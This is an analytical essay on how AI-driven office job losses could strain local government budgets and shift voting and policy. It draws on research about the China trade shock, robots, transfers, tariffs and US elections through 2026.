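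The results hold up fairly well. Feler and Senses checked whether the exposed zones had already been cutting spending in the 1980s and found, if anything, the opposite. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022) repeated the analysis in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"* and found it generally robust. They also found that much of the fall in spending was on fixed assets, such as buildings and roads, and that exposed governments ran down more of their cash and investments. A town can cut spending on fixed assets and draw on its savings for several years before residents notice much difference, and by then it has less money to repair the damage.

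The study also suggests that the estimated tax loss for the imaginary town is too low. Feler and Senses estimate that each 1 per cent fall in household income reduced the revenue that local governments raised themselves by 2.0 per cent. One reason is that houses lose value even when their owners keep their jobs. In the town, where a tenth of all wages disappear, the loss could be closer to $6 million than $3 million. But a wage loss that large is well beyond the usual loss in the study, so the estimate may not hold. The town could raise its tax rate, but then people with less income would pay a higher rate on cheaper houses. Cities that tax wages directly, as many in Ohio do, would lose revenue sooner.

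Grants from other governments did not fill the gap because, on average, they stayed about the same in exposed zones. This was partly because grant formulas depend on population and on poverty figures that officials update slowly. When imports also hit the rest of a state, grants to its local governments fell because the state was losing revenue too.

This problem is worse with job losses from AI than it was with those from imports. The state could help Hickory because its other towns were doing better. But if office jobs disappear across a state, its tax revenue falls just when all its towns need help. The federal government could borrow to help them, but it supplied only about 8 per cent of the grants that local governments received.

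### Living on transfers

Federal money reaches declining places mostly through payments to people, such as pensions and medical care, rather than through grants to their governments. *The Great "Transfer"-mation* (Fikri, Eckhardt and Glasner, 2024), a study for the Economic Innovation Group, found that these payments grew from 8.2 per cent of personal income nationally in 1970 to 17.6 per cent in 2022. About one county in ten received a quarter or more of its income this way in 2000, but more than half did by 2022. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond puts the share at about 5 per cent in Arlington, Virginia, and 53 per cent in McDowell County, West Virginia.

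Ageing explains most of the national increase. Programmes for poor people account for only 11.4 per cent of it, so the rise mostly does not reflect growing poverty. Lost earnings matter much more for the differences between places. In 95 per cent of counties, transfers range from $9,000 to $18,000 per person, while other income ranges from $23,000 to $69,000. A high transfer share therefore often reflects low earnings rather than unusually large payments.

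Muncie, Indiana, followed this path after several large plants closed. Non-transfer income per person in its county fell from 85 per cent of the national average in 1995 to 60 per cent in 2010. Residents now receive nearly $3,000 more per person in transfers than other Americans, but Fikri and colleagues attribute most of the rise in transfers' share of income to the collapse in earnings. In the county around Johnstown, Pennsylvania, which lost its steel plants in the 1980s, transfers are more than $5,000 per person above the national average, while other income is almost $23,000 below it. Earnings there did not rebound at all after the recession of 2007–2009.

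A large retired population is not enough to make a place dependent. Sarasota County, Florida, and Roscommon County, Michigan, have equally old populations, but Sarasota attracts retired people who bring savings, while Roscommon's population aged without a similar influx. In 2022, residents received an average of $38,500 from investments in Sarasota and only $9,000 in Roscommon. If AI raises share prices and reduces office work, it could help both Sarasota's retired people and the businesses that serve them, while Roscommon gains little.

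Transfers support local economies because people spend them in local shops and clinics. But those businesses, like the hospital that replaces a furniture factory, sell little to the rest of the country, so the place has less to withhold.

### Do transfers weaken accountability?

According to the rentier-state argument, governments that live on outside money will pay less attention to the people they govern. Argentina's provinces are a good test of this because they have similar responsibilities but depend on federal money to very different degrees. Buenos Aires province covers about half of its spending with its own taxes, while Formosa, La Rioja and some others cover less than 10 per cent (Gervasoni 2023, in *Cuatro Décadas de Federalismo y Democracia*).

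Carlos Gervasoni, a political scientist in Buenos Aires, argues that large federal transfers protect governors from voters. A governor can use the money to hire much of the local workforce and buy advertising in local newspapers without taxing residents heavily. Private firms come to depend on public contracts. Few people can then oppose the governor without risking a job or a business.

Election results fit this account, with the same party winning all eight elections for governor between 1983 and 2011 in seven provinces. *Los Efectos de las Trasferencias Federales sobre la Competitividad Electoral Subnacional* (Gervasoni, 2017) compared the governing party's vote with federal transfers as a share of the provincial economy, adjusting for oil and mineral royalties, inflation, growth and development. In heavily subsidised provinces, the transfers gave governing parties an advantage of more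 than 10 per cent of all votes. The exact size is uncertain, partly because figures for provincial economies existed only for 1993 to 2000 and Gervasoni had to extend them to other years. Still, *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Regimes* (2010) had also found that provinces with more of this money were less democratic, a result that held under several statistical methods.

The effects of outside money may depend on who controls it as well as how much there is. *Fiscal Origins of Subnational Democracy* compares Tierra del Fuego and Santa Cruz, the two Argentine provinces that receive the largest transfers. It argues that when a province passes more of the money on to municipalities, mayors gain the means to challenge the governor. Michael Buehler, reviewing Gervasoni's 2018 book on the subject, doubts that the theory applies to countries where national formulas leave local politicians little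 discretion. Outside money may also do less harm if it arrives after a place has built capable institutions, as it did in Norway.

The Argentine result is a poor guide to Muncie because a mayor in Indiana can't take away a resident's pension for supporting an opponent, and American local governments on average still raise most of their own revenue. Financial dependence also doesn't seem to make people loyal to whoever is in power. Cardinal News' *Who depends most on the federal government* (2024) reports that the rural counties most reliant on federal money voted most heavily for Donald Trump, whose party did not hold the White House at the time. In Canada, New Brunswick has long relied on federal equalisation payments, yet its governing party lost office after the elections of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2024.

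Regions that depend on transfers can have unusual power in national politics. Thirteen Argentine provinces with 14 per cent of the population elect 54 per cent of the senators, and the presidents Carlos Menem and Néstor Kirchner both came from heavily subsidised provinces. The United States also gives extra weight to thinly populated states, and rural areas depend more on transfers than cities do. A region's politicians may therefore be able to get money from the capital while its residents struggle to remove them from office. If so, counting senators would overstate the residents' political leverage.

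A declining American region would face greater danger if federal money began to arrive as grants that a governor could hand out freely, and if public jobs replaced most private ones.

### Taxing AI and sending the money back

A national government could tax AI profits and share the money with places that have lost jobs. In the example, a federal tax of 21 per cent on the insurer's extra $48 million would raise about $10 million, more than enough to replace the town's lost $3 million. But the company might shift some of its profit to a country with lower taxes.

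The surcharge on AI use that Irwin and colleagues propose would be harder to avoid because it applies where people use the AI, rather than where a company reports its profits. But it would cover only final consumption, so the insurer's purchase of AI to process claims would probably be exempt. Even if a 10 per cent surcharge applied, it would raise only $1.2 million from the insurer. The insurer's headquarters might also count as the place of use, in which case the town would have no special claim to the money.

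Suppose, though, that the government solves these problems and pays generously. Write the town's budget as

$$R=\tau Y+G$$

where $Y$ is total local earnings, $\tau$ is the share that local taxes take and $G$ is grants. At the start, earnings are $600 million, the local tax share is 5 per cent and grants are $20 million, so the budget is $50 million. If local earnings fall by a tenth, the town loses $3 million, or 6 per cent of its budget. The mayor has a strong financial reason to care.

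Now suppose that AI eliminates 80 per cent of local earnings and the government raises the grant to $60 million. Local taxes bring in only $6 million, but the total budget is $66 million, about a third larger than before, so the schools could improve. Yet if the remaining earnings fall by a tenth, the town loses only $600,000, less than 1 per cent of its budget. The mayor has more to gain from lobbying for a larger grant than from helping residents find work.

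The national government also has less financial reason to prevent the town's decline. It used to lose income tax when the town declined, but its revenue now comes from AI companies that can operate without the town. A fixed formula written into law would stop a governor from using the money to reward supporters, but a later government could change the formula. If it did, the town's residents would have very little work to withhold in protest and would have to rely mainly on their votes.

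## How local job loss has changed voting

People who lose their jobs can still vote, so a place that has lost its work might influence governments through elections. Places in America and Europe that lost factory work to imports or robots mostly moved towards the nationalist right, and in the United States import competition also raised turnout. AI may not have the same effect. Its early growth in American counties coincided with gains for the Democrats, but that result comes from counties where firms were hiring people with AI skills, so it is a poor guide to how people vote after they lose their jobs to AI.

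### Chinese imports and American elections

Congressional districts rarely match local labour markets, partly because politicians often draw the boundaries to help their own party. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) linked imports with votes by dividing the country into 3,772 pieces, each the part of a county that lies in one district. They gave each piece the import exposure of its commuting zone, calculated with a shift-share measure, and weighted each piece by its share of the district's voting-age population. Their main comparison covers 2002 to 2010, when most district boundaries stayed the same.

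The table compares places at the 75th percentile of exposure with those at the 25th, after adjusting for industry, region, population and earlier votes.

| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed place |
|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–2010 | −0.5 points (no clear change) |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
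| Campaign donations from the most left-wing third of donors, 2002–2010 | about +35% |
| Campaign donations from the most right-wing third, 2002–2010 | about +23% |
| Fox News' share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 point |

Republicans became much more likely to win seats without winning more votes, probably because votes moved in different directions in different districts. Exposure seems to have helped Democrats in safe seats and Republicans in competitive ones. If a party's share falls from 70 to 64 per cent in one district and rises from 48 to 51 per cent in another of the same size, it loses votes overall but gains a seat. The estimates for each type of district are too imprecise to prove this explanation, but exposure made narrow Republican victories more common and landslides rarer.

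The 11.8-point figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero to about 23 points. Exposure made no clear difference to which party won seats in 2004, 2006 or 2008. It made a large difference in 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, brought many new members into Congress. That difference lasted until at least 2016. Most of the growth in Chinese imports had already happened by 2008, so voters may have taken years to react, or they may have needed candidates who offered them something new.

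The winners were also less moderate. By 2016 a more exposed district was about 13 points more likely to have a representative from the conservative half of the Republican Party, judged by campaign donors. Moderate Democrats accounted for most of the matching losses. The Republican gains came from counties with a white majority. Where white residents were a minority, liberal Democrats gained about 21 points at the expense of moderate Democrats. Republicans gained overall because 370 of the 432 districts in the study had a white majority. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a false finding, and they call their overall evidence "strong though not definitive".

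The finding on presidential elections is the least certain. Che and colleagues, studying elections from 1992 to 2008, found that exposure to Chinese trade hurt Republican presidential candidates. Autor and colleagues reply that the study covers an earlier period and combines elections in which a president was seeking re-election with those in which none was. They also calculate that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and therefore the presidency. But Donald Trump won each of those states by less than a percentage point, so almost any factor that shifted the vote by a point could have decided the election.

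### Brexit, robots and the radical right

British regions that faced more Chinese competition voted more heavily to leave the European Union, as Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018). Their companion study of fifteen western European countries, *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), found that harder-hit regions gave more support to nationalist parties and the radical right. Both studies use the same basic comparison as the American one.

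Robots had similar effects. In *Political machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen compared American local labour markets by how many robots their industries had installed, and found that Trump gained more in 2016 where robots had spread further. They too calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot use had not grown in the years before the election. Both calculations could be correct, because the election was so close that removing any one of several causes could have changed the result.

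Comparisons of regions can't show whether the people who lost work are the ones who changed their votes. Surveys of individuals can misjudge who was affected, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot in 2005 may be working in a shop when interviewed and seem to be at no risk from robots. In a 2021 study of western Europe, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig instead estimated which job each person would probably have held, given their age, sex and education and the jobs that existed in their region before robots spread. People who were more vulnerable on this measure were more likely to support the radical right. This makes it harder to argue that declining regions moved right only because younger or more liberal residents had left.

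### Economic decline, culture and immigration

The economic geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose gave the best-known account of these votes in *The revenge of the places that don't matter* (2018). He argues that for decades governments and many economists treated big cities as the source of growth and advised people elsewhere to move or commute to them. Once-prosperous places were left with few opportunities, and their residents felt that nobody in power cared about them. They could not make employers return, but they could vote to damage a system that seemed to work only for the cities. In his account, local decline influences people's votes more than their own poverty does, so a comfortable pensioner in a declining steel town may vote the same way as a laid-off steelworker.

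The rival explanations are culture, social status and immigration. Diana Mutz, a political scientist, followed the same American voters from 2012 to 2016 in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018). Changes in their own finances did little to predict who moved towards Trump, while worry about the standing of white Americans, and of the United States in the world, predicted it much better.

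This finding undermines the idea that people vote according to their own finances. It is weaker evidence against Rodríguez-Pose's account, which concerns the fortunes of a place. Colantone and Stanig found that the import shock affected how British people voted whether or not their own jobs were at risk. They also found that regions with more immigrants were no more likely to vote Leave, except when the researchers counted only immigrants from countries that had recently joined the European Union. If immigration were the main cause, the overall number of immigrants should have mattered more.

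Economic loss may also be what makes cultural differences matter politically. Autor and colleagues discuss three ways this could happen:

- Falling tax revenue and rising need make residents compete for public money, and each group backs the politicians it expects to favour it.
- People who lose standing as workers begin to identify more with their nation or ethnic group. They then want protection from foreign competition, and may care less about redistribution from rich to poor.
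- Politicians notice the discontent and campaign on divisive subjects to bring out their core supporters.

All three would explain why the same imports pushed white-majority and minority-majority counties in opposite directions. That is hard to explain by lost income alone or by a national drift towards conservatism alone. Autor and colleagues cannot separate the three, but there is some extra evidence for the second, because exposure to imports also increased support for protectionist trade policy.

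They also suggest that trade had such a strong political effect because the job losses it caused fell on an identifiable group of people in particular places. AI exposure is spread much more evenly. If accounts clerks in Louisville and Seattle lose their jobs in the same year, neither can easily blame a more successful city for taking the work. They might blame technology companies, foreigners, or nobody in particular.

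### Whether people stop voting

Turnout rose in the districts hit by Chinese imports, so these places didn't lose influence through people giving up on elections. Average turnout among registered voters was 46.7 per cent in 2002 and rose by 3.3 points over the next eight years. The more exposed districts in the comparison gained an additional 2.6 points. Campaign donations also rose faster there, which suggests parties were competing harder for these seats.

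Charles and Stephens found in *Employment, Wages, and Voter Turnout* (2013) that when jobs and wages grew more slowly in an American county, more people voted for governor, but turnout in presidential elections did not change. An older theory in political science holds that angry people are more likely to vote than contented ones. Charles and Stephens propose instead that people who work less have more time to follow politics. That would explain why the effect disappears in presidential elections, which even busy people hear about.

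Studies of individuals suggest the opposite. In *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982), Steven Rosenstone found that unemployed and poor Americans were less likely to vote, because coping with money troubles left them little attention for politics. Both findings can be true of the same town. Suppose 5 per cent of its voters lose their jobs and their turnout falls by 10 points, while turnout among the other 95 per cent rises by 3 points because they are worried. Turnout in the town then rises by about 2.4 points, and politicians would hear more from homeowners worried about house prices than from the unemployed.

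The net effect on turnout depends on how many people lose work. If half the town's voters lost their jobs and everyone reacted in the same way, turnout would fall by 3.5 percentage points. The China shock caused nothing close to that much job loss, so the rise in turnout that accompanied it is weak evidence about a future in which AI does most work.

Autor and colleagues measure turnout only among registered voters, so their figures could also hide a fall in the number of people voting. In a place with 1,000 adults, if 700 are registered and 327 vote, turnout is 46.7 per cent. If 100 people then drop off the register and 300 of the remaining 600 vote, turnout rises to 50 per cent even though fewer people voted. There is no sign that this explains the result, but votes per adult would better measure a place's political weight.

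### AI hiring and the 2024 election

Office workers in growing cities may react to AI quite differently from factory workers. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared about 2,700 American counties in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. They measured the spread of AI by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. A county's score is

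$$\Delta AI_c=\sum_j\left(\frac{AI_{cj,t}}{V_{cj,t}}-\frac{AI_{cj,t-1}}{V_{cj,t-1}}\right)\times\frac{E_{cj}}{E_c}$$

$AI_{cj}$ is the number of advertisements in county $c$ and occupation $j$ that list AI skills, and $V_{cj}$ is the total number of advertisements for that occupation in that county. The last fraction is the occupation's share of the county's jobs in about 2009. The change in the brackets is from 2019 to 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers compared counties within the same congressional district and adjusted for Chinese imports, robots, Covid-19 and many other differences.

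A one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.4 percentage points and made a county 6.4 points more likely to flip to the Democrats. Antoniades and colleagues think that AI hiring improved local economies and that moderate voters rewarded the party of the sitting president, Joe Biden. In surveys, moderates in areas with more AI hiring were less likely to be unemployed and more likely to approve of Biden. AI jobs may also have attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

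The evidence for that second mechanism is mixed. In a panel of about 5,900 people, those who moved to districts with more AI hiring were better educated, but no more likely to call themselves liberal. People who didn't move were more likely to be Democrats if their district had more AI hiring, but there was no such link among movers.

The size of the main effect is hard to believe. One standard deviation is about one more AI job advertisement per thousand, so in a county with 20,000 job advertisements and 100,000 voters, 20 more advertisements for AI skills would go with 3,400 more Democratic votes. That is possible only if the advertisements are a sign of a much broader boom. Applied across the full range of scores, from 0.7 to 10.1 standard deviations, the estimate would put the highest-scoring county 32 points further towards the Democrats than the lowest.

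The paper's data may also contain errors. Its summary statistics show the Democratic share rising by an average of 5.0 points across counties between 2020 and 2024, although Kamala Harris won a smaller share of the national vote than Biden had. They also show a rise of almost 71 points in one county. A mistake in combining election records from several sources might explain both figures, and could affect the main result.

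The score has weaknesses of its own:

- The list of AI skills includes Kubernetes, which manages software running on many computers, and "automated testing", a routine part of programming. Ordinary software hiring can therefore count as AI adoption.
- No single town could affect the national import growth behind the China estimates, but here the change in advertisements is local. If a large company opens an office in a county for reasons unrelated to AI, it may change both the score and the vote.
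- Antoniades and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of how badly employers need workers, but the number of job seekers cancels out of the formula. If a county's advertisements fell from 1,000 to 500 while ten still asked for AI skills, its score would rise as its job market got worse.

The researchers also ran a placebo test. Few firms used AI between 2016 and 2020, so AI hiring should have had no effect on votes in that period. The estimate for the Democratic vote share was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But counties with more AI hiring were already 2.7 points more likely to flip to the Democrats, a statistically significant difference. Antoniades and colleagues treat the test as passed. With four outcomes checked, one significant result by chance would not be very surprising. But this result is also what we would see if these counties had been moving towards the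 Democrats before ChatGPT existed.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, it measures the effect of AI hiring, not displacement. A town that loses a claims office to AI may have no job advertisements that mention AI skills, and it would then appear unaffected in the study. Antoniades and colleagues say that they capture only the early deployment of AI and that white-collar workers could face more displacement later. If voters were rewarding Biden for a strong local economy, which is the study's first proposed mechanism, the same boom should help a Republican president, and job losses should hurt one.

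### Why exposed counties vote Democratic

*The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings study by Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. Those 62 have three-quarters of the 100 counties' population. By comparison, Democrats carried fewer than one in five of all American counties that year.

This is mostly because programmers, analysts and marketing staff work in cities, and cities vote Democratic for reasons much older than AI, including the education of their residents. Muro and colleagues call this sorting and do not claim that AI changed anyone's vote. They measured exposure using records of how people use Claude, giving tasks that Claude does with little human input twice the weight of tasks that a person works on with it.

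The differences between states are small. Exposure is between 13 and 17 per cent in Massachusetts, New York, California and the District of Columbia, and between 10 and 11 per cent in Mississippi, Wyoming, North Dakota and Nevada. Bhaskar Chakravorti of The Fletcher School calls the exposed cities the "Wired Belt" and expects their voters to become an important political force. Fortune (2026) cites Chakravorti's estimate that one-sixth of vulnerable jobs are in swing states. That is no more than their share of the population, since the seven swing states of 2024 have about 18 per cent of the country's people.

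Voters who moved rightward after the China shock had political leverage because they often lived in places where a small shift could change the result. By contrast, many of the people most exposed to AI live in San Francisco, Manhattan or Seattle, where the Democrats would win the general election even after losing several points. The main exceptions are Georgia and Arizona, swing states that are among the fifteen states most exposed to AI. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are also swing states but have only moderate exposure.

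In a safe city, discontented voters have more influence in a party's primary elections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, argues that such voters have already begun to use this influence in New York. In June 2026, candidates backed by Mamdani, the city's democratic socialist mayor, defeated Democratic members of Congress in several districts, and Lichtenberg attributes part of their success to professionals' fear of AI. But New Yorkers have many other reasons to want change, such as high rents, and Lichtenberg doesn't compare New York with less exposed cities. The argument is a guess, though a reasonable one about where such voters could have an effect.

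Neither party has won these voters' trust on AI. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) describes polls in which 53 per cent of Republicans and 73 per cent of independents wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Only 20 per cent of Americans thought Republicans would handle AI better, and 19 per cent thought Democrats would.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape important races. However, Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm found that only 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote. About four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy,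 according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Someone who can't find office work might well answer "the economy", so these polls can't rule out that AI affected votes by affecting jobs.

The swing gives little sign of a separate revolt in exposed places. The political scientist Hopkins (2026), in *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026*, reports these changes in the Democratic vote since the 2024 presidential election:

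| Group | Change in Democratic share |
|---|---|
| White voters without degrees | +7 points |
| White graduates | +5 points |
| Other voters without degrees | +13 points |
| Other graduates | +9 points |

Graduates hold a large share of the jobs most exposed to AI, but their votes shifted less than those of people without degrees. Hopkins describes a shift that was mostly uniform across the country. The Center for American Progress' *Working-Class Voters Shifted Toward Democratic and Independent Candidates* also finds a shift among working-class voters in nearly every Senate race. These comparisons are crude because they group people by education and class rather than by AI exposure, putting a graduate nurse with a graduate programmer and a school secretary with a roofer.

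A proper test would compare the swing in places that lost office jobs with the swing in similar places that didn't. Places differ little in their exposure to AI, so an effect on votes would be as hard to detect as an effect on jobs. In the trade study, even a wide gap in exposure shifted the presidential vote by only about one point.

Graduates whose jobs are exposed to AI may have more influence in elections than laid-off factory workers had, because of their higher turnout. Jacobin's *The Democratic Coalition Still Has a Class Problem* (2026) reports that early surveys suggest graduates made up an unusually large share of the midterm electorate. The office clerks and secretaries who would find it hardest to get other work mostly lack this turnout advantage.

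Workers' worry about AI may also take time to affect their votes. At the webinar that Mills describes, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, talked about young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and going into debt to learn skills that AI would make useless. He said voters were angrier about a world "less and less in their control" than about anything specific that AI had done. Exposure to Chinese imports did not clearly change which party won House seats until nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization, and ChatGPT had been available for only four years when Americans voted in 2026.

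## Whether votes from declining places change policy

Candidates can easily visit a furniture town and promise to save its jobs. If they win and put a tariff on imported furniture, the town gets a policy it wanted, but its people are better off only if the tariff brings them work or income. American places hit by Chinese imports soon got some attention from their representatives, but large tariffs did not come until 2018, and by 2023 they had produced no measurable gain in local jobs.

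### When living close together helps

Workers who live near one another find it easier to organise. In *Geography, international trade, and political mobilization in US industries*, Busch and Reinhardt (2000) found that, among American manufacturing industries exposed to trade, workers in geographically concentrated industries agreed more about trade policy, gave more to political campaigns and were more likely to vote. They attribute this to the workers' greater ability to act together rather than to politicians campaigning harder in such places.

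European evidence supports that explanation. The Netherlands elects its parliament from a single national constituency, so parties have no districts to target. Even so, *Industrial Location and Voter Participation in Europe* (Busch and Reinhardt, 2005) found that workers in geographically concentrated trading industries were substantially more likely to vote than those in dispersed ones, both in the Netherlands and across eight European Union countries.

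Whether votes from declining places win seats depends on the electoral system. Suppose a country has ten districts of 100,000 voters each, and 30,000 of those voters work in one industry. A fifth of those workers, or 6,000, switch from one main party to the other.

- If they all live in one district, the gap between the parties there changes by 12 points. That is enough to flip a seat held by 10 points, but not one held by 30.
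- If they are spread evenly, the gap changes by 1.2 points in every district. Usually that flips nothing, but it could flip several seats if several races are very close.
- If parties receive seats in proportion to the national vote, the 6,000 votes count the same wherever the workers live.

In *How Institutions and Geography Work Together to Shape Policy*, Rickard (2018) argues that parties in proportional systems with several districts respond more to geographically dispersed groups because they need votes across the country. Where each district elects one member by simple plurality, as in the United States and Britain, politicians have more reason to help concentrated groups. Rickard (2012) found support for this pattern in subsidies from fourteen developed countries. This is only a tendency, and Spain, which has a proportional system, still gave generous subsidies to car plants in Barcelona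 and Valencia.

American sugar cane shows what a concentrated industry can obtain. According to Rickard (2022), in *Economic Geography, Politics, and the World Trade Regime*, subsidies give sugar cane farmers an extra $369 million a year, and nearly 60 per cent of that goes to 17 growers in Florida. The money goes to farm owners, and field workers may see little of it.

Office workers threatened by AI would find it harder to win protection than workers threatened by imports. When Chinese furniture undercuts a factory, the factory's owner and workers both want protection and can lobby for it together. But an insurer gains from replacing its claims staff with AI, so the staff would have to organise against their employer. The trade studies therefore probably overstate how much influence office workers would get from being geographically concentrated.

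### The extra weight of swing states

American presidential candidates compete mainly for the few states that either party could win. *A Swing-State Theorem, with Evidence* (Ma, McLaren and Chalak, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this affects policy. In the model, voters care about both policy and which party governs, and most states lean towards one party. Both parties end up choosing policies that give extra weight to people in the state that leans towards neither.

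Ma and colleagues test the theory on American tariffs, which favour industries in swing states. The size of the bias implies that a voter elsewhere counts 82 per cent as much as a swing-state voter in tariff policy. In an earlier version of the study, Ma and McLaren (2018) estimated 77 per cent.

A tariff that brings swing-state residents $90 million and costs everyone else $100 million would leave the country $10 million worse off. But at a weight of 0.82, the cost counts as only $82 million, so politicians who want to win would adopt the tariff. At the same weight, a Californian still counts for 82 per cent as much as a Georgian, so the theory gives only limited support to claims of powerlessness.

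### How Congress responded to Chinese imports

*How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) examined votes in the House of Representatives from 1990 to 2010. Members whose districts were hit harder by imports voted for more protection on trade bills but did not change their voting on anything else. The response was strongest among members most at risk of losing their seats.

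Import competition had no effect on whether members won re-election or faced a challenger from their own party. Feigenbaum and Hall think the members' trade votes protected them. If so, members could keep their seats without voting for better unemployment benefits or more money for schools.

The trade votes were also too few to change much. Rickard reports an estimate that each $1,000 of imports per worker made a protectionist vote 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points more likely. A rise of $2,000 per worker in all 435 House districts would therefore add roughly 6 to 18 protectionist votes. That could decide a close vote, such as the House's 217 to 215 approval of a Central American trade agreement in 2005. But the average American tariff on Chinese goods was still only 3.1 per cent at the start of 2018, more than sixteen years after China joined the World Trade Organization.

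### What the 2018–2019 tariffs did

By the end of 2019 the first Trump administration had raised that average to 21.0 per cent. In *Help for the Heartland*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) measured how much the new tariffs protected each of 722 commuting zones. They counted an industry as more protected if it sold mostly within the United States and its foreign competitors came from countries facing large tariff increases. They weighted the industries by local employment and tracked jobs monthly through 2023.

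The table gives the estimated effects for average levels of exposure, in percentage points.

| Policy | Share of people with a job, 2018–2023 | Trump's share of the two-party vote, 2020 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American tariffs | +0.07 | +0.81 |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| American farm subsidies | +0.003 | +0.04 |

The estimated job gain from American tariffs is too small to distinguish from zero, and the margin of error makes an average gain much above 0.2 points unlikely. The political gain is clearer but also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 1.5 points. Autor and colleagues calculate that without these effects Trump would still have won the presidency in 2024, but he would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan and carried Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes.

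Protected firms' sales rose, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices. The firms also raised spending on machinery considerably more than spending on pay. In the first two years, average tariff protection was associated with an extra $157 of income per person, roughly two-thirds of which went to owners, but this gain faded by 2023.

Autor and colleagues suggest that voters were rewarding Trump for confronting China and trying to defend American jobs. Voters do not seem to have thought the tariffs were an economic success. People in protected places were no more likely than others to say their household income had risen. In a national poll from August 2019, 80 per cent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60 per cent agreed that American consumers had to pay for them.

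They support this by comparing places with more and less exposure to the China shock, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The predicted Republican gain was 1.07 points in places with above-median exposure and 0.46 points elsewhere. But the first group also received about 2.3 times as much tariff protection, and its predicted gain was about 2.3 times as large. The extra protection could therefore account for the whole difference, even if voters in both groups responded equally to a given tariff. The poll is better evidence for their explanation.

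These places had enough political leverage to get the tariffs, but the tariffs did not make employers need them again.

Farming regions fared better in the same trade war. China and other countries retaliated against American crops, mostly hurting safe Republican areas, and the federal government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation. The payments measurably raised local employment. Aid to these areas cannot be explained by a rule that only swing states get help. Farmers are well organised, and many live in thinly populated states that have as many senators as the largest states. North Dakota and Montana received high payments per person although retaliation affected them relatively little. The payment formula may explain this, but the pattern is also consistent with these states' weight in the Senate.

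### When people blame a machine

Voters can demand tariffs against China because they believe a government can stop imports, but they may be less hopeful that it can stop a technology. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compares the effects of robots and Chinese imports on turnout between 2000 and 2016. Both reduced household income by similar amounts, but only robots lowered turnout. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure lowered turnout in presidential elections by about 1 percentage point, mostly among people whose jobs were most at risk.

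Unlike the earlier evidence on imports and turnout, Chugunova and colleagues' result does not depend on who was registered, because they adjusted for the number of adult citizens.

In an online experiment, people thought layoffs caused by automation were more inevitable than layoffs caused by imports, and harder for the federal government to deal with. Parties also campaigned less in places affected by robots, running fewer and cheaper advertisements there. The advertisements they did run there were more likely to discuss jobs lost to trade. Low turnout in these places may be a cause or a result of this neglect, and each would make the other worse.

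AI could follow either pattern. Many Americans already want the government to regulate it, which suggests they do not think it is beyond control. But if they come to see layoffs caused by AI the way they saw layoffs caused by robots, the places that lose the most jobs could become easier to ignore.

Dispersed job losses may also provoke less anger about the fate of a place. *Geography of Grievance* (Kim and Pelc, 2026) compares job losses in industrial hubs, where one industry is unusually common, with losses in other local industries. Kim and Pelc surveyed more than 7,300 Americans. Workers in concentrated industries had more old school friends in the same trade, and people with such ties were more likely to think politicians should prevent layoffs. Job losses in hubs also did more to convince residents that their region had lost standing. These losses were associated with greater support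 for Trump in 2016, while equal losses elsewhere were not.

Martinsville, Virginia, had a fifth of its workers in furniture and knitted outerwear. Few places depend that heavily on accounts clerks, and fewer still would make the job part of their local identity. If 60 employers in a town cut 300 clerks between them, residents may never think of it as a town that AI ruined. Residents of a call-centre town might, because the workers there share an employer and the cause of the losses is obvious.

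### Where exposed voters have weight

Every American state elects two senators, so states with few people have far more senators per resident. The example below uses four places where Muro and colleagues found high AI exposure and four where they found low exposure, with rounded population estimates from the Census Bureau.

| Places | Population | Senators | People per senator |
|---|---|---|---|
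| California, New York, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia | 67 million | 6 | 11 million |
| Nevada, Mississippi, North Dakota and Wyoming | 7.6 million | 8 | 0.95 million |

A resident of the second group has about twelve times as much weight in the Senate. The 21 least populous states together have slightly fewer people than California, and they elect 42 senators while California elects two.

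The District of Columbia is the extreme case. It has about 700,000 people, more than Wyoming or Vermont, but no senators, and its House delegate cannot vote on the final passage of bills. It has three electoral votes, but it is so safely Democratic that neither party needs to compete for them. Congress can also overturn its local laws, so residents cannot rely on local government for protection either.

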